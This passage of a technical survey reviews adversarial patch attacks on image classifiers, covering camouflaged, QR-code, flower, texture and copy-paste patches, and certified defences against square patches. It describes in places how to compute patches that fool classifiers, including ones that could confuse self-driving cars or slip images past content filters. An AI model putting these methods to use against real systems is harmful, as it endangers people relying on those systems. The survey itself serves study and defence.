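where p is the probability the classifier gives to a label. The program starts with λ at 1,000 and raises it in steps of 1,000, up to 10,000, until the attack works. Each image therefore gets roughly the weakest attack that will succeed. For printed attacks, the program also rotates, resizes and recolours the pattern against random backgrounds. The formula uses the hardest of these conditions, whereas expectation over transformation uses the average.

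Duan and colleagues computed the attacks on one VGG-19 classifier and tested them on another that they had trained separately. They made a separate attack for each of 150 ImageNet photographs, aiming for a chosen wrong label, such as changing "mailbox" to "entertainment center". AdvCam succeeded on 122 photographs, Brown's method on 101, and faint noise over the main object on 132.

The researchers then recruited 130 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 1,953 judgements of the successful images. The participants called 80.7% of the AdvCam images "natural and realistic", compared with 77.3% of those with faint noise and 19.0% of those with Brown's patch. They saw no untouched photographs, so it is unclear how much higher than 80.7% a real picture would have scored, if at all. The style pictures also came from the same class as the object,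 so a backpack took on the look of another backpack, and the images might have scored lower if it had taken on the look of bark instead.

An attacker can also alter something beside the object. Duan and colleagues altered a price tag so that VGG-19 labelled a revolver "toilet tissue", and altered posters on a wall so that it labelled a parked minivan "traffic light". They also printed patterns and photographed them from various angles and distances. A bark-like pattern on a tree produced the label "street sign", and a Pikachu logo on a jersey produced "Irish terrier". They give examples of the printed attacks but no success rates.

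### Inside a QR code

In *AdversarialQR* (2020), Chindaudom, Siritanawan and colleagues put an adversarial patch inside a QR code that a phone can still scan. People are used to black and white squares they cannot interpret, and the working code was meant to give passers-by an obvious reason for the patch to be there. The group described the method in more detail in *Surreptitious Adversarial Examples through Functioning QR Code* (2022).

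To make a universal, targeted patch, the program first generates a QR code from a web address or other text. It keeps the code's black squares fixed and changes only the rest of the patch. It optimises these free pixels over random positions and quarter turns, much as Brown and colleagues did. It moves on to the next photograph when the classifier gives the target label with 90% confidence, or after 500 attempts.

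Training sometimes turns the free pixels black too, which makes the code unreadable to the phone. To restore the contrast, the researchers added a small amount of brightness, τ, to every black pixel outside the code's own squares. They displayed the patches on a computer screen and raised τ until a Samsung phone could scan them, at about 42 for a round patch and 48 for a square one. But the extra brightness weakened the attack. At a τ of 80, the classifier's average confidence in the target label "panpipe" was almost zero over 3,492 photographs.

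The researchers concluded that the round patch was stronger and easier to scan, and suggested that the square's corners and edges interfered with the attack. However, the round patch was also larger. It was 100 pixels across and covered about 8.8% of a 299-by-299 image, while the square was 74 by 74 pixels and covered about 6.1%. Size could therefore explain the result equally well.

In another test, the team applied five square patches to 70,000 photographs and counted any wrong label as a success. The success rate was 95% for photographs of valleys and 94% for forelands, but only 5% for odometers and monarch butterflies. The team concluded that large, repetitive scenes are easier to attack than objects with distinctive details. The rates also partly reflect ImageNet's overlapping labels. One photograph can show both a valley and a lakeside, so even a weak patch may change the label, and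 some of these photographs would have been mislabelled even without a patch. The researchers ran this test before adding the extra brightness, so the rates do not necessarily apply to codes that a phone could read.

A patch computed on Inception v3 also worked on two other classifiers, succeeding on valley photographs 80% of the time against ResNet-50 and 96% against VGG16. *Adversarial Halftone QR Code* (2024) developed the idea further. The 2022 experiments tested whether a phone could read the code, but not whether people found the patch suspicious.

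### Searching among artificial flowers

Doan and colleagues published an attack in 2021, revised in 2022, that uses "universal naturalistic adversarial patches", or TnTs. Their generator learns only to draw flowers, unlike PS-GAN's, which is trained to attack. The attacker then searches the generated flowers for one that fools the classifier.

They trained a GAN on 945 flower photographs collected from Google Images. Its generator, G, turns a list of 128 random numbers, z, into a picture of a flower. They then froze the generator and searched for a z that reduces

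ℓ(x′, target label) − λ · ℓ(x′, true label)

where x′ is a photograph with the flower G(z) pasted in and ℓ is the classifier's loss for a given label. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw a random z and a batch of photographs.
2. Generate the flower, cut away its background, and paste it into the lower right corner of each photograph.
3. Run the classifier and calculate how each of the 128 numbers affects the loss.
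4. Change every number by 0.01 in the helpful direction, and repeat up to 20 times.
5. If the flower fools the classifier on enough of the batch, test it on a separate set of photographs. If it fails, start again with a new z.

Cutting away the background gives each patch the outline of its flower. The outline is irregular, but the search does not optimise it separately from the picture.

The patches covered 10% to 20% of the image. Doan and colleagues used 100 photographs to search for the patches, then tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Four flower patches, made for VGG-16, Inception v3 and WideResNet50, produced their target labels on 94.1% to 95.1% of images. One of them, which made WideResNet50 classify images as "conch", succeeded 91.8% to 96.5% of the time at nine positions, although the search had used only the lower right corner. The method also worked on a face-recognition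 model, which labelled up to 97.3% of photographs of other people as Barack Obama.

A large flower might cause errors by covering part of the picture. To check this, the researchers pasted in 256 real flowers, each covering about 20% of the picture. The error rate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs rose from 21.1% to 30.5%, far too little to explain the attack. The targets of the attack's four flowers were custard apple, artichoke, pineapple and conch. The researchers say they chose the targets at random, but three of the four are plants, and a flower may share their textures.

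Flower patches computed on WideResNet50 caused errors on more than 60% of images when tested on other classifiers. A flower patch computed on SqueezeNet caused errors on only 36% when tested on WideResNet50, not much more than the 30.5% for ordinary flowers. These transfer tests counted any wrong label as an error, so they do not show whether an attacker without access to the target classifier could force a chosen label.

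Two groups of 250 people judged whether the patches looked natural. In the first group, the artificial flowers received 90.0% of votes for "natural", compared with 12.0% for Brown's patches and 0.4% for LaVAN. In the second, the artificial flowers received 89.6% and real flower photographs 97.2%. The participants judged the patches as pictures, not as part of a scene, and the researchers acknowledge that a flower can look out of place in some settings. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) similarly criticises GAN-based patches because the generator often receives only random noise or a label, and so adapts poorly to complex scenes.

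### Matching the picture underneath

Williams and Li, in *CamoPatch* (2023), addressed this problem by making each patch resemble the area it covers. They look for a patch δ that minimises

‖x − δ‖₂, on condition that the classifier gives a wrong label

where x stands for the pixels underneath. The patch is a square of 40 by 40 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, or about 3.2% of the area. It works for one image only.

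The program builds the patch from 100 semi-transparent circles on a black background. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. The circles show through one another, but the finished patch is an opaque square that replaces the pixels beneath it.

The attacker needs to see only the classifier's scores, not its weights, so the program improves the patch by trial and error. It makes small random changes to the circles and runs the classifier on the result. Until a patch fools the classifier, the program looks for changes that bring the classifier closer to a wrong label. If the old and new patches both fool it, the program keeps the one that looks more like the original pixels. At every fifth step, the program tries a new position for the patch instead of changing the circles. Early in the search, it sometimes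 accepts a worse position, which helps it avoid settling on one too soon. It can query the classifier up to 10,000 times for each image.

Williams and Li compared CamoPatch with Patch-RS, which uses an undisguised patch of the same size and also relies only on the classifier's scores. They started from 1,000 photographs that each classifier labelled correctly, so an accuracy of 10% under attack means the attack succeeded on 90% of them. "Difference" in the table is the distance between a successful patch and the pixels it covers.

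| Classifier | Accuracy, CamoPatch | Accuracy, Patch-RS | Difference, CamoPatch | Difference, Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 15.9% | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 8.0% | 19.0% | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacked images | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| WideResNet-50-2, trained on attacked images | 13.0% | 14.4% | 0.14 | 0.74 |

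Training ResNet-50 on attacked images did not make it harder to fool, but did force the attacker to use more visible patches. The average difference nearly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.15.

No human viewers took part. Pixel distance is a reasonable guide to appearance when it is very small, but it does not reflect where the change is. A change with the same pixel distance could go unnoticed in gravel but stand out on a face. Dutta and Zhang's blended rectangles, described earlier, continued this line of work in 2025.

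### Painted patterns on warships

Camouflage can also cover much of a large object. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied patterns that would make a classifier mistake a frigate for a civilian ship. They compared their patterns with dazzle camouflage, the bold shapes that navies painted on ships in the two World Wars. Dazzle made a ship's course, speed and distance harder to judge, but did not necessarily make the ship harder to see.

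The team drew a mask by hand on each of 500 greyscale photographs of frigates. They set the mask to 90% opacity and blurred its edges so that any pattern inside it would look painted on. They trained a generator to fill the mask with a pattern that a ResNet classifier would label civilian. As a control, they filled the mask with pieces of cruise ships and with a checkerboard. Every classifier still confidently labelled these control images military, so covering part of the ship was not enough to change the label.

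The generators trained against a single classifier produced stripes. One pattern, computed on an 18-layer ResNet that distinguished frigates from cruise ships, fooled that model on five of six test photographs. It fooled a 34-layer ResNet with the same training data on only one. It had no effect on three models trained on a much larger collection of military and civilian ships.

The researchers also trained a generator against four ResNets at once, aiming to push each model's confidence in "military" below 25%. Each model labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian but still labelled at least one military. The researchers tested this pattern only on those four models, so the result does not show that it would work on an unknown one. All these figures are rough because each test used only six photographs.

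The study did not test how the ships looked to people. A sailor would presumably notice the stripes, but might not realise that they were meant to fool a computer.

### Does a disguise weaken the attack?

Sharma and colleagues say, without giving figures, that most efforts to hide a patch from people make it less effective, because a strong attack needs large changes with few restrictions. Some loss of strength is to be expected, since natural-looking patches are only some of the possible patches. A search limited to them cannot find a stronger patch than a search of all patches, provided both find the best one available. The restriction can be severe. In the flower attack, the search controls only 128 numbers, although a patch of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 colour values.

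Doan and colleagues provide the most useful measurement, because they tested their method with and without the disguise. Their flower patches had to cover at least about 10% of the image to work well. When they let the generator change, so that it no longer had to draw flowers, patches covering only 2% of the image produced the target label in 98.1% of cases, averaged over 14 labels. LaVAN patches of that size had done so in 74.1% of cases. By this measure the disguise required roughly five times the area, though the tests with and without flowers used different target labels. Brown's tie-dye patch needed about three and a half times the area of the plain one.

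Two other studies seem to show that disguise does not reduce an attack's success, but the comparison in one of them, AdvCam, does not isolate the effect of the disguise. AdvCam fooled its classifier on 122 photographs, compared with 101 for Brown's patch. However, it could alter the whole region of the main object, while Brown's patch had to fit inside a circle within that region. Duan and colleagues found that a larger region could raise AdvCam's success by up to 40%.

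With patches of equal size, CamoPatch was more successful than Patch-RS on most models. It requires the classifier to give a wrong label and improves the patch's appearance only as far as that requirement allows. On a difficult image, it therefore tends to produce a more visible patch rather than fail. CamoPatch also has the advantage of adapting each patch to one image and position. A universal patch has to work on thousands of photographs, so it has much less freedom to blend into any of them.

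Two studies from 2026 suggest that disguise is a greater disadvantage when the attacker lacks access to the model, though neither tested an ordinary image classifier. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attacked person re-identification, in which a model searches a collection of images for other pictures of the same person. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the correct pictures rank near the top.

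One study made natural-looking patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture in stages. The study added an adversarial change to the model's compressed internal version of the picture, and the unchanged decoder then produced the final patch. It computed the patches on one re-identification model and tested them on that model and a second one.

| Patch | Precision, known model | Precision, unseen model |
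|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial, undisguised | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

The natural-looking patch was almost as damaging as the undisguised one on the known model, but much less so on the unseen model, where the top-ranked picture still showed the right person 87% of the time, compared with 97% without a patch. Claudel and colleagues attribute this to the restriction on the patch, which limits the adversarial features it can carry to other models. The same might happen with classifiers, but the flower attack's transfer tests cannot confirm it because they did not compare the flowers with undisguised patches on the same pairs of models.

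The other study, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put a patch disguised as a red camellia on pedestrians' T-shirts in a driving simulator. The aim was to make a self-driving car see a stop sign. Their objective adds a penalty for any departure from the flower photograph:

L_total = L + k · ‖patch − flower‖₂

where L is the attack's loss and k sets the strength of the disguise. They first tried other pictures, including a mountain scene, but these worked poorly. The camellia did better because its colour and form already resembled a stop sign.

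The object detector used to compute the patch detected a stop sign in 32.6% of tests with the patch and 0.7% with the plain flower. The researchers then tested the patch on a driving agent that uses a different model. When the picture was split between two pedestrians walking beside the car, the patch stopped the car in five of ten runs. The plain flower stopped it in three, and ordinary T-shirts in one. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be due to chance. The agent also reported more stop signs per pedestrian with the plain flower than with the patch. Most of the effect on the driving agent may therefore have come from the flower's resemblance to a stop sign rather than from the adversarial pattern. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues warn that anyone could confuse a car by printing a camellia on a T-shirt, without knowing how to compute a patch.

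### Hiding from people and hiding from a patch detector

People judge whether something belongs in a scene, while a patch detector measures properties such as roughness or influence on the label, so each can catch patches that the other misses.

Many people would ignore a QR code on a wall, but Local Gradient Smoothing, the filter that darkens rough areas, would probably darken it. The smallest standard QR code is 21 squares wide. In a patch 74 pixels wide, each square is at most about 3.5 pixels across, so every 15-by-15 window contains many sharp edges between black and white. The earlier calculation showed that two such edges can be enough to trigger the filter. Anyone can see a plain black sticker, but its interior is perfectly smooth and has no edges to trigger the filter.

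It is less certain whether defences would catch the flower patches. A flower that makes a classifier label 95% of photographs "conch" must strongly influence the label, however natural it looks, so Digital Watermarking, which removes influential regions, might find it. But that defence worked less well on patches covering 10% or more of the image, and the flowers are at least that large. Some defences trained on noisy patches do fail against flowers, more because of how the defences were trained than because of how people perceive the flowers.

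Williams and Li write that camouflaged patches are difficult for both people and computer vision systems to perceive, but they measured only pixel distance and the classifier's predictions. The closest they came to testing detection was an attack on a classifier protected by PatchGuard, which masks part of the network's internal features. CamoPatch reduced the classifier's accuracy to 3.2%. The undisguised, highly visible Patch-RS did almost as well, reducing it to 5.8%, so the camouflage can explain little of the result.

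Even if a detector finds a disguised patch, removing it may destroy useful information. Chindaudom and colleagues point out that a system that erases an adversarial QR code also erases the information in it. Removing every QR code as a precaution would erase the genuine ones too.

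## Ordinary textures and photographs used as patches, from 2020

In most of the attacks described so far, a program adjusts the content of the patch until the classifier makes a mistake. An attacker can instead search for an existing texture or photograph that misleads the classifier. Earlier research on how classifiers recognise objects gave some reason to expect this to work.

### Texture bias and Shape-Network

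In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks (CNNs), the family of classifiers that includes VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used style transfer, the technique behind AdvCam, to give the object in one photograph the texture of another. A ResNet-50 labelled their picture of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

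The test used 1,280 of these pictures from 16 everyday categories, and only answers that matched either the shape or the texture counted. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks' tendency to classify by texture became known as texture bias.

One possible reason is that a classifier can do well on ImageNet using only small details. The researchers tested a modified ResNet-50 that processed each window of 9 by 9 pixels separately, without using the relationships between windows. The correct label was still among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

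To remove this shortcut, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survived, but the texture no longer indicated the class, and the small-window network scored only 10.0% on the new images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, but its accuracy on normal photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. The team then trained another version, Shape-ResNet, on both sets of images and fine-tuned it on normal photographs alone, which raised accuracy to 76.7%.

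### How PatchAttack chooses a texture

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses the textures of ImageNet classes as patches. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's score for each label, and makes a new set of patches for every image.

The attacker first prepares a dictionary of textures using VGG19, a network that need not resemble the target. For each training photograph, a program finds the regions that matter most to VGG19's label and masks out the rest. It then computes Gram matrices, which record which features occur together and are also used in AdvCam. It sorts the results for each class into 30 groups, averages each group, and generates a texture image from random noise to match each average. The dictionary holds 30,000 textures, 30 for each of the 1,000 classes, and the attacker can reuse it against any ImageNet classifier.

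To attack a photograph, a small neural network called the agent picks five numbers for each patch. Two give the patch's position in the photograph, one selects a texture, and two determine which part of the texture to cut out. The program pastes in the resulting square, runs the classifier and computes a reward:

targeted attack: r = ln p(target label)

untargeted attack: r = ln(1 − p(true label))

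If a patch raises the target label's probability, p, from 1% to 20%, the reward rises from −4.6 to −1.6. The agent starts by choosing more or less at random, and reinforcement learning then makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. If one square does not fool the classifier, the program leaves it in place and trains another agent to add a second, and so on up to a limit.

### Covering an object and adding false evidence

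Yang and colleagues compared these textured squares with plain rectangles. In the plain version, the agent chooses the corners of three rectangles and, in one variant, their colours. The reward includes a penalty for the area covered. Yang and colleagues also reran a 2016 attack that places grey rectangles by random sampling.

The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs, 72.8% of which it labelled correctly before the attack. The queries are the average number of times the attacker ran the classifier per photograph, with a limit of 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

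| Patches | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Area | Queries | Targeted success | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, random sampling | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Grey, chosen by agent | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 | – | – | – |
| Coloured, chosen by agent | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Textured, squares of 4% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
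| Textured, squares of 2% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 983 | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |

For an untargeted attack, plain rectangles are almost as good as textured squares. They take about ten times as many queries but cover only a moderately larger area. On another network, MobileNet-V2, the coloured rectangles covered 4.1% of the image, slightly less than the 4.6% covered by the larger textured squares.

Texture matters a great deal in a targeted attack. Yang and colleagues argue that a plain patch removes information from the image but adds none, so it can hide a dog's face but cannot supply signs of a leopard. This is a little too simple, because even a flat colour seems to give the classifier some evidence. Coloured rectangles produced the chosen label for about a quarter of the photographs, and choosing the colour also reduced the area needed in the untargeted attack.

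The two kinds of patch also differed in other ways. The plain attack used three rectangles of any size, while the targeted textured attack used up to ten squares of a fixed size. A further test helps to rule out the search method as the explanation. With random sampling, the targeted success rate was 24.8% for coloured rectangles and 99.8% for textured squares of 4%. The second rate was as high as with reinforcement learning, which mainly reduced the number of queries, from 14,345 to 8,643.

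Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary computed patches could replace the dictionary. They used the method of Brown and colleagues to compute one patch for each class on VGG19, each covering about 9% of the image. These patches produced the target label 98.2% of the time on VGG19 but at most 1.7% of the time on four other networks. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the textures are better suited to attacking unknown models. But the program had thousands of attempts to choose and place a texture for each photograph, while the other patches were computed in advance without any feedback from the new networks.

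A dictionary of textures still limits the attacker to the textures it contains. *Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced Patch-RS, the undisguised attack that Williams and Li compared with CamoPatch. Patch-RS uses random search to change the patch's pixels as well as its position. The paper reported that this attack beat earlier score-based attacks, including one that used reinforcement learning, by a large margin.

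### A denoising network and Shape-Network

Yang and colleagues next attacked a 152-layer ResNet defended by feature denoising, which smooths the network's internal features by averaging each one with similar features elsewhere in the image. Its designers had also trained it on images with faint adversarial noise. The defence worked well against such noise. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, its accuracy was still 45.5% after 100 attack steps.

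Coloured rectangles still reduced the network's accuracy from 61.6% to zero. They covered an average of 0.48% of the image, less than a tenth of the area they needed on the standard ResNet-50. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is about the area of a 16-by-16 square. The textured attack was somewhat harder than on ResNet-50. Using squares that each covered 4% of the image, it produced the target label for 94.6% of photographs, covered 13.4% of the image in total and took 13,932 queries.

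The likely reason is that the network had learned to withstand small changes to every pixel, while a patch makes large changes to a few. A plain rectangle also contains no noise for the averaging step to remove. The researchers did not attack an undefended 152-layer ResNet, so it is unclear whether the defence made the network more vulnerable to plain rectangles.

The attack worked almost exactly as well against Shape-Network, their name for the shape-reliant network of Geirhos and colleagues. This network had seemed a more suitable defence, because a few squares of leopard fur should not make a classifier that relies on outlines label a dog as a leopard.

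| Targeted attack with textured squares of 4% | Success | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| Shape-Network | 100% | 10.3% | 9,229 |

Yang and colleagues describe Shape-Network as trained on the repainted images, but they probably tested a version that no longer relied on shape. They report its accuracy on normal photographs as 73.7% in their results table and 77.7% in the text. Both figures are far above the 60.2% of the network trained only on repainted images, and they fit Shape-ResNet, whose training ended with normal photographs. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, report that a ResNet trained on repainted images goes back to choosing texture 79.7% of the time after fine-tuning on ImageNet, close to the 77.8% of the standard ResNet in their tests. If Yang and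 colleagues attacked Shape-ResNet, their experiment gives little evidence about whether relying on shape protects a classifier. Later researchers also tested free-form patches on Shape-Network.

The denoising network may be better evidence. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found that three networks trained on faint adversarial noise classified images by shape about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for standard networks. They did not test the denoising network, but its training was similar, so it may well have relied mostly on shape too, in which case doing so did not protect it.

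### Whether current classifiers still rely on texture

The evidence for texture bias is disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the false texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. The transferred texture also keeps colours and fragments of outlines.

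They preferred to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing each photograph while preserving its edges, and broke up small shapes by cutting each photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

| Viewer | Accuracy kept with texture weakened | Accuracy kept with small shapes broken up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
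| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 93% | 65% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95% | 76% |

By this test, the older ResNet-50 depends mostly on small shapes, and newer models depend less on either cue. The test is flawed because the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, by the researchers' own measures, and shuffling creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images were exceptions and depended much more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above.

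Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not recognise the textures in the original cue-conflict images. Their new test presents clear shapes and clear textures in separate images. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old one. Two families of large recent models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, had a preference for shape. More accurate models tended to use both cues better.

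In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They note earlier findings that these models rely more on shape than the image-processing networks inside them do. They also printed the name of one object across a picture of another. When a model named one of the two objects, it named the pictured one between 29.4% and 96.5% of the time, depending on the model, and the rate varied even within one model family. The words filled most of the image, unlike a small patch, but they are another kind of false evidence that needs no optimisation.

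Current classifiers therefore seem to rely less on texture than the 2018 results suggested, and ResNet-50 may never have relied on it so heavily. Textured patches might still fool them. The "textures" in PatchAttack probably carry colours and small shapes as well, since the program makes them by matching Gram matrices, much as style transfer does. Burgert and colleagues identify small shapes as the cue that older CNNs depend on most. A model that uses both shape and texture can also be misled by false texture. None of these newer studies tested patches, and Yang and colleagues tested only CNNs designed by 2018, so it is unclear how well their dictionary would work today.

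### Photographs pasted in without changes

PatchAttack uses textures that a program has redrawn from photographs, whereas a copy-and-paste attack uses an unaltered photograph as the patch. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) reports that people have already used a form of copy-and-paste attack to get pornographic images past content filters.

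The group wanted to find errors in classifiers that a person could describe in words. They used an image generator to compute patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. These patches contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. They then pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light onto a photograph of a bee, and the classifier's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. They found similar errors by hand for a few other pairs of classes, usually trying no more than ten pictures for each. They show the six best results out of 50 photographs, so these examples do not give a success rate.

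Pasting in a picture of the target is not enough to fool the classifier. When the researchers used randomly chosen photographs of the target class as patches covering a sixteenth of the image, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search. For each pair of classes, their program works as follows:

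1. Compute a few artificial patches that change the first class's label to the second.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 candidate images, nearly all of them ordinary photographs, through the classifier, and record the features in its last layer before the label.
3. Select the 300 candidates whose features are most similar to those of the artificial patches, leaving out any for which the classifier ranks the target among its ten likeliest labels.
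4. Paste each candidate at random positions in 50 photographs of the first class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The program therefore uses optimised patches only as a guide to which photographs to try. The classifier was an 18-layer ResNet, and the pasted photographs were large, covering about 15% of the image.

The team first paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 photographs selected, 6.9% produced the target label at least half the time. Crops from photographs of the target class did only slightly better, at 10.4%, even though they show the target. Some errors are easy to explain. A photograph of a cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, presumably because cats often sit in cartons in the training photographs. Others are stranger, such as red cars that lead the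 network to give the label "fiddler crab".

Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. The researchers tried to make the network classify ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic object, such as street signs and fire engines. Of the 1,000 selected photographs, 54% fooled the network on at least one image, but only one photograph fooled it on at least half of the images. The artificial patches usually fooled it on more than half.

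### Defences that look for signs of optimisation

Some defences look for traces that optimisation leaves in a patch, such as unusual roughness. An unaltered photograph has no such traces, because the search only selects the photograph and its position, without changing its pixels. A defence could still look for the straight edges of the pasted rectangle or for an object at the wrong scale. But if someone puts a real cat next to a real envelope, those clues disappear too, and the remedy has to be a better classifier.

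Retraining may help. For five pairs of similar classes, Casper and colleagues retrained the network on images with and without generated patches, and its accuracy rose by an average of 60 percentage points. They did not test whether retraining also protected it from pasted photographs.

PatchAttack's textures are a less extreme case, since a program draws them, but without using the classifier under attack. Yang and colleagues tested them against Local Gradient Smoothing, the filter that darkens rough areas. Targeted success fell only from 99.7% to 97.5%, although the patches had to cover 13.3% of the image instead of 10.0%. An attacker who can see the filtered classifier's scores does not need to know about the filter, because the agent will more often choose textures that still earn a high reward.

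A defence against optimised patterns would still be useful against an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, because ordinary photographs used as patches rarely make a classifier mistake an image for a chosen, unrelated class. It would offer much less protection against an attacker who will accept any error. On ResNet-50, three plain grey rectangles covering 6.6% of the image were enough to cause an error, though the attacker had to run the classifier nearly 10,000 times per photograph to find where to place them.

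## Guarantees against squares and what they say about other shapes

Patches that are plain grey rectangles or unaltered photographs contain nothing unusual for a filter to detect, and adaptive attacks had already defeated the early filters with noisier patches. From 2020, researchers developed defences that come with a certificate, a proof that no patch of the stated sizes and shapes, whatever its pattern, can make the defended classifier mislabel a particular image. The proof does not cover other sizes or shapes.

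### What a certificate proves

In the notation of the mask formula, an image x with the correct label y has a certificate if

D( (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ P ) = y for every mask M in R and every P

Here D is the defended classifier and R is the set of masks the attacker may use, such as a 32-by-32-pixel square in every possible position. P can be any image a screen can display. The certificate therefore holds whether the square contains noise, a flower or a QR code, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

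A guarantee against square patches also holds for any shape that fits inside the square, as *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* points out. A star-shaped patch, for example, is equivalent to a square patch whose remaining pixels match the photograph. A shape that extends beyond the square needs a separate proof.

Researchers measure certified accuracy on labelled test images, because the certification procedure has to check the classifier's answers against the correct ones. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a certified accuracy of 61.6% against one square covering 2% of the image. No attacker limited to one square of that size can reduce accuracy on those test images below 61.6%. Accuracy under a real attack may be higher, because an image can lack a proof even when no attack on it would succeed. For new photographs, the figure is only an estimate.

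### Intervals instead of pixel values

Chiang and colleagues produced the first certificates for patches with interval bound propagation, which gives each pixel a lowest and a highest possible value. A pixel under the patch could have any value, so its interval runs from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its known value. The method then computes, layer by layer, the range each number inside the network could take.

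Most layers multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and add a constant. For these layers, the output interval has

midpoint′ = W · midpoint + b

half-width′ = |W| · half-width

where W contains the weights, |W| the same weights without their signs, and b the constants. Suppose that one unit computes 2p − 3q + 1, where p is a pixel under the patch and q is a pixel outside it with the value 0.2. The midpoint is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 and the half-width is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The unit's value must therefore lie between 0.4 and 2.4, whatever colour the attacker chooses. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, and the program does the same to both ends of the interval.

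The calculation ends with a range of possible scores for each label. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other label, no texture can change the answer. This proof covers only one patch position. A 5-by-5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image, so the program repeats the calculation for each one and certifies the image only if they all pass.

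The intervals are never too narrow, but they are often wider than necessary. Suppose the score for "cat" is the unit's value, u, and the score for "dog" is u + 0.5. "Dog" always scores higher, but its range, 0.9 to 2.9, overlaps the range for "cat", 0.4 to 2.4, so comparing the two ranges doesn't prove that "dog" wins. Chiang and colleagues avoided this problem in the last layer by calculating the range of the difference between the two scores, but excess width still builds up in earlier layers.

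Chiang and colleagues therefore had to train their networks to produce tight intervals. For their largest CIFAR-10 network, training on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so they used 20 random positions at a time, which took about 15 hours. They still checked every position before issuing a certificate. The network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% against a 5-by-5 square. Its clean accuracy was 47.8%, compared with about 89% for the same network with ordinary training. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

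### Training on squares, testing on other shapes

Real patches are not always square, so Chiang and colleagues also calculated certificates for other shapes, using networks trained only on squares. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

| Images | Patch area | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
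| MNIST | 4 pixels | 91.6% | – | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| MNIST | 16 pixels | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST | 25 pixels | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 pixels | 50.8% | – | 46.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 pixels | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 pixels | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

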